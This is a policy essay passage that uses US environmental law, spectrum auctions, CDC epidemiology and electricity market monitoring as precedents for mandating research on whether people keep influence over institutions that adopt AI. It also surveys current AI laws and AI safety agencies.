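In the US Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how to find the numbers instead of setting a single one like 23. Section 108, quoted here from OpenJurist's *42 USC 7408*, requires the agency to list widespread pollutants that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". For each one, the agency must then publish "criteria", which summarize what scientists know about the pollutant's effects, and set a national limit under section 109. The limit must be "requisite to protect the public health" with an "adequate margin of safety".

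The agency may not weigh the cost of compliance when it sets the limit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* notes, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2001. The legal dispute therefore turns on health effects, which gave epidemiologists and toxicologists an unusually direct role. If the agency could have traded deaths against the price of filters, economists would have had much more of the work. (Costs do come in later, when states decide how to meet the limit.)

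Congress added regular review in 1977. The official text on GovInfo requires a "thorough review" of the criteria and standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. An independent committee of seven advises the agency. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §7409*, a summary of the section, the committee must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a state air pollution official, and it also advises on where more research is needed. Each review can then draw on studies of the gaps that the previous one identified.

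The history of lead shows the strength of this arrangement, which is that courts can make the agency act, and its main weakness, which is that someone has to sue first. The EPA at first preferred to reduce lead in petrol without setting a limit for lead in air. In 1976 a federal court ruled that the agency had to list lead as a pollutant, because the agency accepted that lead was harmful and came from many sources. The EPA set a limit in 1978 and kept it for 30 years, although the law required a review every five years. An environmental group in Missouri sued over the overdue review, a court imposed a timetable, and in 2008 the agency cut the limit to a tenth of its old value.

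The wording also creates a scientific difficulty. Researchers have found no clear level of fine particles below which harm stops. They can estimate how many deaths a lower limit would prevent, but they cannot determine scientifically which limit is "requisite". The agency has to decide how much risk to accept, and then defend that decision as if it followed from the evidence.

### Assessment before the decision

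President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970. Section 102(2)(C) requires an agency that proposes a major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment" to write "a detailed statement" about it, but the Act sets no limit on pollution. It was the first federal law to rely on impact statements, according to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in a federal guide to administrative procedure. The political scientist Lynton Caldwell had advised the bill's Senate sponsor to include a provision forcing agencies to act, because a declaration of policy alone would be easy to ignore.

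The current text of U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) requires an environmental impact statement to cover the action's reasonably foreseeable effects, any unavoidable harm, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including the consequences of doing nothing. The statement must also compare short-term use with long-term productivity and identify any irreversible commitment of resources. If the effects are not significant, or nobody yet knows whether they are, a shorter environmental assessment is usually enough, and agencies exempt some categories of routine action.

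A less famous provision, section 102(2)(B), requires agencies to develop methods for giving "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values" appropriate consideration alongside economic and technical ones. Congress knew that nobody had good measures for much of what it wanted to protect. Society-level alignment has the same gap, since people's influence over an institution is also largely unquantified.

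Each new road, dam or drilling lease raised similar questions about different land and water, and consultants soon built businesses on answering them. The courts made the duty hard to avoid. In 1971 a federal appeals court rejected the Atomic Energy Commission's practice of letting its licensing boards ignore environmental issues that no party to a hearing had raised. But the duty is only procedural. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the act prohibits "uninformed" agency action, not unwise action, so an agency can proceed with a damaging project if it has properly described the damage.

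This gave agencies a reason to write long statements with judges in mind, because they could lose a lawsuit for omitting an effect but not for adding pages. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took about four and a half years on average. How much of that time went into useful analysis is disputed, and changes of plan and shortages of staff or money also caused delays.

### Aims with a date attached

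The US Federal Communications Commission used to give out radio licences through lotteries and comparative hearings, in which applicants argued over who deserved them. President Reagan proposed auctioning spectrum without success, and *The New Spectrum Auction Law* (Allard, 1993) describes several further failures in Congress. Congress finally authorised the auctions in a deficit-reduction bill, partly because it expected them to raise $10.2 billion over five years. President Clinton signed the bill on 10 August 1993.

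The statute let the regulator assign licences through "competitive bidding" but left nearly all the details open. It set aims for the regulator: deploying new technology rapidly, creating opportunities for small firms and other groups, recovering part of the licences' value for the public, and promoting "efficient and intensive use" of the airwaves. It also gave the regulator until 8 March 1994 to write the rules and until 7 May to begin licensing a new generation of mobile services.

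These aims conflict. The highest bidders will often be large companies, and a discount for small firms can reduce revenue or give a licence to a firm that uses it less well. The law also barred the regulator from assigning a band of frequencies to a particular use on the basis of expected revenue. An auction designed only to raise the most money would not have satisfied the statute, so the regulator had to work out which rules served the aims together. It had seven months to do so, and both it and the bidders turned to economists who studied auctions. The law required a report to Congress by September 1997 comparing the methods, which gave the regulator a reason to learn from each sale.

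The regulator adopted its general rules on time but held its first auction somewhat late, in July 1994. Allard had predicted confusion and litigation, and warned that swindlers would use the auctions to take money from small investors, as they had with the lotteries.

A power like this is easier to lose than a permanent duty. According to an amendment note on CounselStack, the regulator's authority to grant licences by auction was due to expire on 9 March 2023. Congress let it lapse and did not restore the general authority until July 2025, when a new law extended it to September 2034. During the gap, economists were still interested in auction design, but the regulator had much less use for their findings.

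### Research that has to be ready for a hearing

The communication scholar Liora Salter called work done under such duties "mandated science", which she defined as science "either produced and/or interpreted for the purposes of public policy" (quoted in Making Science Public's *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science*, 2014). It includes new studies that an agency commissions and the work of committees that must make recommendations based on existing studies.

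Deadlines are the most obvious difference from ordinary research. A University of Colorado comparison gives typical periods of 90 days to four years, set by statutes, courts or political events, whereas academics can usually take as long as a question needs. The committee may have to answer before the best study is finished. Its answer can also depend heavily on which studies began five years earlier, so someone who wants to influence a review has to begin well before it opens.

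Officials also want more certainty than researchers can offer. *Mandated Science* (Salter, Leiss and Levy, 1988) begins with captan, a pesticide common on fruit. In 1977 it emerged that a laboratory had falsified data used to register many pesticides, and Canada had to reconsider them. Salter joined an expert panel on captan in 1981. No one could demonstrate that it was dangerous in the amounts people were likely to eat, but animal studies gave grounds for concern. The most practical conclusion was that people should wash their fruit. A government has to decide whether farmers may spray next season, even when an academic could simply call for more research.

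Grundmann (2016), in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*, argues that experts interpret knowledge so that their clients can act on it, and that the knowledge only has to be good enough for this purpose. Making Science Public describes a drug advisory committee whose members each vote on whether a medicine is safe and effective overall. No single discipline can settle that question, so members vote partly on matters outside their own training.

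Adversarial review changes the research too. Jasanoff's *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* describes how opponents expose the weak points in scientific claims during rule-making, and regulators must then assemble a plausible scientific case for their decision. This happened to the 1995 air pollution study of 151 metropolitan areas, which became central evidence for the EPA's 1997 limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The researchers had promised confidentiality to the people they studied, so they gave the data to an independent institute, whose outside team largely reproduced the findings in 2000. Few academic studies get such a check. It also took several years and cost a good deal of money, and a weaker study might have failed it even if its findings were right.

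Someone who reports that a ministry's staff have lost influence to its software should expect the same treatment. If the report used Moon and Boudreaux's decisive-coalition measure, for instance, the ministry's lawyers would first question which decisions the analyst counted and whether a system that screens applications "takes part" in a decision. These objections would remain even with better mathematics, but they would be much easier to answer if two teams coded the same decisions independently and published how often they disagreed.

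### How the American duties shrank

The environmental laws also show that a mandate can narrow without anyone repealing it. Congress amended the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023. Legal Planet's *The 2023 NEPA Amendments* (2024) observes that the subject then depended rather less on judge-made law. Environmental impact statements are now limited to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex proposals, excluding citations and appendices, and agencies normally have two years to finish them. An agency deciding what level of review it needs does not have to do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice between alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable.

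In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House environmental council to propose withdrawing the rules that had guided all agencies since the late 1970s. The council withdrew them that spring and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026, so each agency now relies on the statute and its own procedures. A July 2025 law lets a project's sponsor pay a fee of 125% of the review's expected cost in exchange for a one-year deadline for a full statement or a six-month deadline for an assessment.

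The largest change came in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board's environmental impact statement was about 3,600 pages long, but an appeals court found that it didn't adequately cover the extra drilling at one end of the route and the extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that judges must defer substantially to an agency's choices about scope and detail, and that the board did not have to assess the effects of separate projects. The other three agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what others would do with the oil.

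These changes are defensible, because reviews had delayed clean energy as well as oil, and few readers could have used 3,600 pages to make a decision. But the changes also reduce the number of questions an agency has to answer. The withdrawn rules had required agencies to consider cumulative effects, meaning the combined result of many actions that each do little. Gradual disempowerment is almost by definition a cumulative effect. If Congress copied the current approach for AI, a benefits office could assess its own software, find a small effect, and treat automation at the tax office, the courts and the job centre as separate projects.

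The Clean Air Act has narrowed as well. In November 2025 the EPA asked a federal court to strike down the stricter fine-particle limit it had set in 2024. It argued that it had tightened the limit without the thorough review the act requires, though Congress wrote that requirement to keep standards up to date. In February 2026 the agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, which had obliged it to limit emissions from vehicles. It argued mainly that the act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles for the sake of the global climate. Climate research can continue without that finding, but one fewer decision now depends on the research.

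### What AI laws oblige anyone to find out

The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming the subject of society-level alignment. Its definition of "systemic risk" covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. The act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models have had to assess and reduce these risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

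The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, turns this broad phrase into a procedure. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also consider other risks to society, but they largely decide for themselves which are serious enough to assess in full. A company can therefore establish that its operators are able to shut down a model, but not assess whether a ministry that depends on the model could still do its work afterwards.

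Article 27 of the AI Act is more promising, though it has attracted less attention. It resembles section 102(2)(C). Before a public body first uses a "high-risk" system, for example to decide who gets benefits, it must describe how it will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm those people might suffer, and how staff will oversee it. It must then notify a national regulator of the results. Under the act, overseers must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but nobody has to count how often they correct the system. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems of this kind.

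Article 34 of the Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty on very large online platforms and search engines. They must assess risks to fundamental rights, public health, elections and "civic discourse", among other things, at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Independent auditors check compliance, and the companies eventually publish their assessments. No other duty in these laws requires companies to examine a social process regularly. The assessments cover how a platform's design affects public debate, but not whether that debate still affects what institutions do.

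American laws on advanced AI mostly concern sudden disasters. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Developers have 24 hours to report incidents that pose imminent danger, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Gradual disempowerment would not meet the definition, however bad it became, because it doesn't result from a single incident. The law requires periodic review, as the Clean Air Act does, but on a smaller scale. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of advanced models and their developers,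 but it doesn't have to reconsider which harms count.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in scope and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

In September 2026 California added two laws on independent checks. SB 813 sets up a framework, described as voluntary by the office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, under which a state agency recognises organisations that can assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. These laws could help create teachable methods, because auditors will need an agreed way of working. In an earlier version of SB 813, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, an audit tested a system against either state law or an advanced safety standard. No current California law requires an AI developer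 to preserve people's influence over institutions, so an auditor checking compliance with state law will have nothing to check on that point.

The White House Accord of September 2026 has even less legal force. President Trump and six technology companies agreed that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the document is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

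| Law or accord | Who must find out | What | By when | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | The model's provider | Systemic risks, including to society as a whole | Throughout the model's life; in force since August 2025 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private ones that use high-risk systems | Likely harm to the people affected, and plans for human oversight | Before first use; from December 2027 | A regulator receives the results; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
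| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Effects on rights, elections, civic discourse and health, among others | Yearly, and before features with a critical effect | Outside audit; fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of advanced models | Catastrophic risk from their own models | Yearly review of the framework; 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
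| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models | Severe risks and safety incidents | From January 2027; 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No developer is obliged to take part | Whether a system meets the law or standard an auditor applies | SB 813 from January 2027 | None for a developer that stays out |
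| White House Accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Whether internal controls work | No legal deadline | None in law |

Society-level alignment rates "partial" on the test for a legal mandate, which is whether anyone breaks the law by leaving the question unanswered. Article 34 and the AI Act's systemic-risk duties cover parts of the question and are backed by fines. Article 27 has the best form but has not taken effect. Every duty of examination in the table applies to a particular AI system, platform or use, and none requires anyone to find out how much of an institution's work still responds to people.

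### Drafting a trigger for unreviewed decisions

A legislature that wanted to fill this gap could borrow from the 1848 act. The following clause is an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary:

> If more than 10 percent of a public office's adverse decisions over four consecutive quarters were automated and unreviewed, the national audit office shall open a public inquiry within 90 days and publish its findings within a year.

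It uses "shall" where the 1848 act used "may", so the auditors could not quietly decline to investigate a powerful ministry. As in 1848, crossing the threshold would only start an inquiry, not prove that anything was wrong. The inquiry would cover why so few people were looking at the cases and whether the office could still decide them itself.

Nearly every word needs a definition. An "adverse decision" might be one that refuses, reduces or withdraws something a person has claimed, or imposes a penalty. This excludes automatic approvals, most of which nobody wants an official to slow down. But it also excludes a planning permission that harms the neighbours, so a statute would probably need to list such cases separately.

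"Automated" is harder to define because software often gives a score and a person formally decides. European data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A drafter could similarly treat a decision as automated if software proposed the outcome or supplied a score that largely determined it.

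Most of the argument would be about what "unreviewed" means. Suppose an office makes 40,000 adverse decisions a year, and software proposes 30,000 of them. Officials never open 3,000 of those files, open 15,000 without recording a reason of their own, and record one for the remaining 12,000. If opening the file counts as review, 3,000 decisions are unreviewed, or 75 per 1,000 adverse decisions, which is below the trigger. If review requires a person with the power to change the outcome to record a reason before the decision takes effect, 18,000 are unreviewed, or 450 per 1,000, more than four times the trigger.

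The office could still lower its rate on paper. If it merged with a branch that makes 160,000 adverse decisions by hand, the same 18,000 cases would give a rate of 90, just as a slum could be hidden in the average of a healthier district. The law would have to define an office by the kind of decision it makes and stop ministries from choosing the boundary. Staff could also paste in the same reason each time. Appeals offer a partial check on this. If tribunals overturn "reviewed" cases as often as similar unreviewed ones, the review may be adding little.

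The data could come from a log of AI recommendations and final decisions, provided it also recorded who opened each file, when, and the reason they gave. Someone outside the office should hold a copy, since a town did not register its own deaths either. Auditors would not need to read all 40,000 files. If they drew 400 at random from an office with a true rate of 450, 95% of samples would give a rate between roughly 400 and 500. For an office with a true rate of 120, the range would be about 88 to 152, which is too wide to show whether the office has crossed the line of 100. Auditors would need a little over 1,000 files to bring the lower end above 100.

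They would also need a list of the systems in use. Since 2024, California has required its Department of Technology to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The department relied on agencies to report their own systems, and its first survey found none, although the state's prisons used software to predict reoffending. With an empty inventory, there would be no systems to count toward the trigger.

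Nobody could defend the threshold at present. Parliament could choose 23 because registrars had been counting deaths for eleven years and everyone could see which towns were above the average. No country publishes a comparable rate of unreviewed decisions, so a threshold of 100 might cover every office or none. A first law would do better to require the count in a common form and set the threshold only after several years of returns.

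## Giving a public agency the question

If a law makes public offices report how many unreviewed decisions they make, somebody has to read the reports. That person needs to notice that a ministry has quietly changed its definition of a review, ask for the missing files, and know that another ministry tried the same thing five years earlier. A dedicated agency keeps people in this work long enough to run studies that take too long for most grants and to teach newcomers on live cases. Many agencies can also demand records that a university could only request.

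### Drafted doctors and disease detectives

The US Communicable Disease Center, today's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), grew out of a wartime programme against malaria around military bases in the South. Its founders wanted it to help the states with every communicable disease, but it had hardly anyone who could investigate one. Alexander Langmuir became its chief epidemiologist in 1949. In *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* (1980), he recalled that his first year of intensive recruiting brought in two young doctors who were interested but untrained.

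He also had to win the work from the National Institutes of Health, whose scientists had a brilliant record of investigating epidemics. The CDC pointed out that its charter from Congress required it to serve the states, and asked whether the institutes would answer every request for help. "Certainly not," their officials replied. "Only the interesting ones." That is a sensible policy for a research institute, but a county with an ordinary outbreak still needs help. The two agencies agreed that each would clear any request it received with the other before sending a team, and the CDC was soon answering almost every request.

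During the Cold War, doctors and soldiers argued, largely in secret, about whether an enemy could attack the United States with disease. Langmuir argued that the country already had too few epidemiologists for peacetime, so it needed more even if an attack was unlikely. Officials could accept this without deciding how real the threat was. *Preemptive biopreparedness* (Fee and Brown, 2001) describes him as using the anxieties of the time to revitalise the CDC.

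The Korean War began in June 1950 and led to a draft of doctors, due to take effect in July 1951. Within one week in September 1950, Langmuir received a series of applications from doctors who wanted to do their service as epidemiologists, and he wrote to medical schools for more. The Epidemic Intelligence Service was approved because of fear of biological attack, but the draft brought in its recruits. Its first class, 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer, reported to Atlanta in July 1951.

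Each officer served for two years, starting with a short course. Johns Hopkins University lent the first teachers. Later, officers with only a year's experience led the course's groups, because Langmuir thought people learn more from a colleague slightly ahead of them than from a senior one. These leaders had to rework every problem and add at least one each year, so the course also trained teachers. About half the officers then went to the CDC's own offices and field stations, and most of the others went to state health departments. All of them had to leave for an epidemic when called. A state official who phoned for help might have a young epidemiologist in the office the same day.

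The CDC also built up shared knowledge of its investigations. Whenever a team set out, the CDC sent a confidential memorandum about the outbreak to officials who needed to know, and the mailing list soon grew to more than 200 people. Every spring the officers met to present their year's work, with ten minutes for each paper and ten for criticism that Langmuir called "often relentlessly critical". Former officers came back for these meetings, usually at the CDC's expense.

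Congress never set aside money for training. All the funds belonged to programmes against particular diseases, so Langmuir placed officers where those programmes could use them. This limited his choice of placements but meant that the officers did useful work from the start. In 1955, some doses of the new polio vaccine caused polio. *Alexander Duncan Langmuir* (Schultz and Schaffner, 2015) describes how his staff established within days that one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had made the harmful doses. Researchers who first had to apply for a grant would have been months late. By 1960, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, the CDC had also taken on venereal disease, tuberculosis and hospital infections.

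Langmuir traced 979 officers who had finished their two years. Of these, 296 had gone into private practice or business, 278 worked full time for universities, and 206 worked for the federal government, including 144 at the CDC. Only 61 worked for state or local health departments, and most of the rest were with other health organisations or still studying. He refused to calculate a success rate from these figures, because some officers had probably settled on public health before they joined, and some of those in private practice were the first to report a new epidemic.

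*Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (Winquist and colleagues, 2022) examined who held five kinds of senior public health post, mostly between 2000 and 2016. Former officers made up 185 of the 353 people, or 52%. Among state epidemiologists the share was 35%, and two-thirds of these alumni had spent their placement in a state or local department. The study can't establish that the training made them leaders, because the programme selects strong candidates. A group of field posts that the CDC fills with its own epidemiologists also raises the overall share, since 90% of them were alumni. Still, probably few other programmes have staffed so much of a field, and this one has been the model for 48 training programmes covering 60 countries.

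### The EPA's inherited scientists

President Nixon's reorganisation plan created the EPA in December 1970 by combining water pollution staff from the Interior Department, air pollution and solid waste staff from the health department, pesticide registration from Agriculture, and radiation standards from the Atomic Energy Commission. The agency therefore opened with more than 5,000 employees, working laboratories and studies already under way. It also inherited old loyalties, such as those of the pesticide staff, who came from a department whose main concern was farming.

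Separate laws on air, water and waste gave the agency its duties, and separate offices formed to administer them. Its Office of Research and Development worked across these divisions. It wrote the scientific assessments behind the air quality limits, and its Integrated Risk Information System estimated how individual chemicals affect health. Other federal and state agencies also relied on these estimates. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency can also order a factory to install monitors, keep records and admit inspectors, a power few researchers have.

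In March 2025, EPA gave a congressional committee a plan to close its research office and dismiss up to 75% of the office's staff, according to The Wildlife Society's *EPA shuts down key scientific office*. EPA announced the closure in July. Fox 32 Chicago's *EPA’s research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off* reports that the office then had 1,540 posts and ten facilities, and was designed to be insulated from politics. The closure was part of a 23% cut in EPA's total staff, which the agency put at 16,155 in January 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported an expected saving of $748.8 million.

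Some of the scientists moved to the offices that write rules on air, water and chemicals. Others joined a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, which opened in October 2025. *EPA finalizes reorganization of research office* (Willson, Bogardus and Borst, 2025) reports that staff feared political meddling and that senators on the spending committee had tried to block the change.

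The agency says science will now be at the forefront of its rule-making, and the argument has some merit. A toxicologist who sits beside the person drafting a rule learns what the drafter needs and when. But the drafter's manager may have a preferred answer, and a ten-year study is easy to postpone when a rule is due in the spring. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* noted in February 2026 that the new office, unlike the old one, is under political supervision, and that the future of the chemical risk programme was unclear. Presidents had also nominated the head of the old office, so the difference is partly one of degree. The Clean Air Act still requires the agency to review the science every five years, but not to keep the staff who know how to write the review.

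The CDC has kept its disease detectives, the officers of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, but in smaller numbers. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service*, which covers 2005 to 2014, gives a typical intake of about 80 a year. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) lists 47 officers in the 2025 class and 40 in the 2026 class. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, more than 1,300 CDC employees received dismissal notices, and about 700 of them were then told the notices were a mistake. The second group included disease detectives, according to *Hundreds of CDC ‘disease detectives’ fired—then reinstated* (Swenson and Aleccia, 2025). In June 2026 the president removed civil service protection from about 8,000 federal posts, including some for epidemiologists and toxicologists. The government can now dismiss these people much more easily, as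 Vergano (2026) explains in *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists*. The order's stated purpose is to let an elected president control officials who influence policy, and it faces several lawsuits.

An agency can also have money but too few staff to spend it. The union for CDC staff counted about 50 programmes that Congress still funds but that have few people left to run them, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). One is the smoking and health office, which has a budget of $246 million but whose permanent staff are on paid leave. The union is a party to the dispute, and the health department replied that the CDC continues to meet its critical responsibilities.

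### Electricity monitors, or market design without an agency

No government has set up an agency for market design. The US communications regulator took up auctions because it had licences to assign, and a nonprofit matches new doctors to hospitals. Electricity provides the steadiest work for market designers, because the auctions run every day and a flaw in the rules can cost customers a lot of money within hours.

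In much of the United States, a regional grid operator collects offers from power stations and accepts the cheapest first. The last offer it needs sets the price that every station receives. Suppose demand is 850 megawatts, and stations that can produce 900 megawatts cost $30 per megawatt-hour to run. One firm owns 300 of those megawatts, and the next cheapest stations cost $80. If everyone offers at cost, the price is $30. If the firm claims that a 100-megawatt station has broken down, only 800 megawatts of $30 power remain, so the operator has to use an $80 station, which raises the price to $80. The firm now earns $50 above cost on each of its other 200 megawatts, or $10,000 an hour.

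Someone has to check whether the station was really broken. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has required regional operators to have a market monitor since Order 2000, issued in 1999. The monitors, mostly economists and engineers, see each station's offers and costs. In its *Policy Statement on Market Monitoring Units* (2005), FERC also asks them to identify ineffective market rules, since a firm can exploit a bad rule without breaking it. When a monitor suspects a violation, it notifies FERC's staff, who decide what to do. The monitor therefore needs analytical skill but not the power to punish.

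Monitors often have to criticise the operator that pays them. RTO Insider's *Lessons Unlearned* reports that Joseph Bowring, the monitor for PJM, which runs the largest American grid, told a 2007 hearing that PJM had tried to muzzle his unit. In 2008 FERC ordered operators to give monitors enough data, staff and resources. It also required monitors to report to the operator's board, excluding the managers who sit on it, according to a presentation published by CEER (2008), the council of European energy regulators. Bowring's unit became a separate company under contract.

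These rules did not end the disputes. RTO Insider reported that two former monitors at another operator, the Southwest Power Pool, said it had fired them for voicing concerns. Western Resource Advocates' *Independent Market Monitoring* (2024) lists that operator and California's as the only two that rely solely on in-house monitors. The others hire an outside firm or use both. In 2019 FERC confirmed that PJM's monitor can file formal complaints about market design, even against PJM. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* (2019) describes this as a change in the monitor's role from adviser to independent body.

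A technical field can have permanent posts inside organisations with other duties, at least if a regulator protects the people who hold them. But the organisation's duties limit their work. An electricity monitor, for example, checks whether prices are competitive. If every firm behaves well but poor households can't pay, that problem is outside the monitor's job.

### Powers, researchers and remit

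An agency that can only advise tends to see more than one that can impose penalties. States had little to fear from a CDC officer, who came at their request and could not fine them. An official might similarly admit to a visiting adviser, but not to an inspector, that nobody in the office reads the software's reasons any more. But the office can ignore the advice. The EPA's rules are binding, which also gives industry a reason to fight its findings and seek influence over its staff. Monitors are a useful middle option, since they cannot change a rule but can take a complaint to a body that can. That role would suit society-level alignment for now. Its measures are too new to survive a court case over a fine, but they are good enough to justify a closer look, provided the adviser has a legal right to see the records.

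Whether the researchers should work inside the regulator is harder to settle. In-house staff take on the dull cases that the National Institutes of Health did not want, and they are available when the rule is due, but one administrator can close their office. Outside researchers are harder to silence, and opponents may find them more credible. The Health Effects Institute, which checked the 1995 air pollution study, gets its core funding from both the EPA and vehicle makers, so neither side can easily accuse it of speaking for the other. However, a regulator that relied entirely on such institutes might wait years for an answer and then have no one able to judge it. A mix is probably better, with enough scientists inside to ask good questions and enough outside to continue the work if the agency's leaders lose interest.

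A security remit attracts funding and staff faster than a general promise of welfare, as Langmuir found. It didn't confine his officers to security, either, and almost all the programme's work was ordinary public health. In *Planning against Biological Terrorism*, Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues (2003) reviewed 1,099 of its investigations from 1988 to 1999. Only 44, or 4%, involved an agent that a terrorist might use, and investigators considered deliberate release in six.

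Expecting the same of AI would be rash. A natural outbreak and a biological attack look alike at first and call for the same skills, so an officer who traces food poisoning is also practising for an attack. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon has much less in common with finding out whether a benefits office could still work without its software, and a security body could do the first for decades without learning anything about the second. Secrecy is another problem, because a field needs open publication, and Langmuir himself complained that scientists could not discuss biological warfare openly. A security plan may also be poorly suited to everyday problems. *A Primer on Biodefense Data Science for Pandemic Preparedness* takes seriously the criticism that American plans built around biological weapons were a poor fit for COVID-19, though it leaves open whether the plans or their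 execution were at fault.

A welfare remit would cover the right subject, but it has fewer powerful supporters and is vague enough that an agency could spend its time on whatever is easiest to count. Langmuir solved this problem by using the security argument to get the posts while keeping a charter that promised help with any epidemic. Without that charter, the programme might have narrowed to the security work that first justified it once the fear passed.

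### Four public bodies for AI

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament defines its duties, and it tests models with the companies' agreement. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute survived the change of government in July 2024, but its emphasis changed. When ministers renamed it, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

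The AI Security Institute does have an interest in society. It has defined systemic AI safety as work on the wider risks of deploying AI, beyond what individual models can do. It has made grants for research into these risks, including what could go wrong as education, healthcare and finance adopt the most advanced systems. This overlaps with society-level alignment, but a hospital could use AI safely while patients and staff lose any say in how the hospital is run. The institute also has a team called Human Influence, but it studies how AI influences people, not how much influence people keep over institutions.

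The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation shows how much a new minister can change an agency of this kind. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes standards but does not regulate AI companies. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it and directed it towards voluntary standards, foreign AI systems, and security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of this required a vote in Congress, which had allowed the earlier institute up to $10 million in 2024. The centre works almost entirely on AI models.

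The EU AI Office has the firmest legal position. The European Commission created it by a decision of January 2024, and the AI Act then gave the Commission powers over the most capable models, which the office exercises. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model and prepare fines. It started with about €46.5 million, mainly from existing budgets, and has had more than 125 staff. An outside scientific panel can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, much as an electricity monitor refers a case to FERC. One of its original units was named "AI for Societal Good", but that unit covered beneficial uses of AI such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.

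The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military. The panel's subject is the widest of the four, and it could cover gradual disempowerment. But its job is to assess existing research, so it can't report a rate of unreviewed decisions that nobody has measured.

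| Body | Legal basis | Money and staff | Powers | Work on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff (2025) | Tests models by agreement | A minority of its work, including persuasion and systemic safety |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of a standards institute; redirected by the commerce secretary in 2025 | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Voluntary tests and standards | Very little |
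| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | About €46.5 million at launch; over 125 staff | Can demand information, evaluate models and prepare fines | Some, through the systemic risks of particular models |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | 40 experts, with help from UN staff | Reports only | Potentially much of it, using other people's research |

None of these bodies has human influence over institutions as a stated duty. Society-level alignment therefore rates only "partial" on the test for a dedicated agency. It gets that rating because British and European officials handle related questions among other tasks. The EU's staff would probably continue this work under a new commissioner, while the British teams depend more on what the next minister wants.

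Existing audit offices might take up the question sooner than a new agency could, just as grid operators gave market designers a place to work. The US Government Accountability Office has a legal right to federal agencies' records, and its head serves a fifteen-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. In 2021 it published a framework for examining agencies' use of AI. Auditors would normally check whether a benefits office's software is accurate and worth its price. To find out whether the office could still decide cases without the software, they would need a method that gives two audit teams the same answer, and someone would first have to fund its development.

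## Paying for research and training

Nobody has developed a method for finding out whether a benefits office could still work without its software, so an audit office can't buy one. Someone has to pay researchers who may fail, and train people before employers have posts for them. Funders did both for the three precedents, although few meant to create the fields that resulted. A charity was short of health officers, a weapons agency was worried about fallout, and a science foundation supported economists who had no client.

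### The first schools of public health

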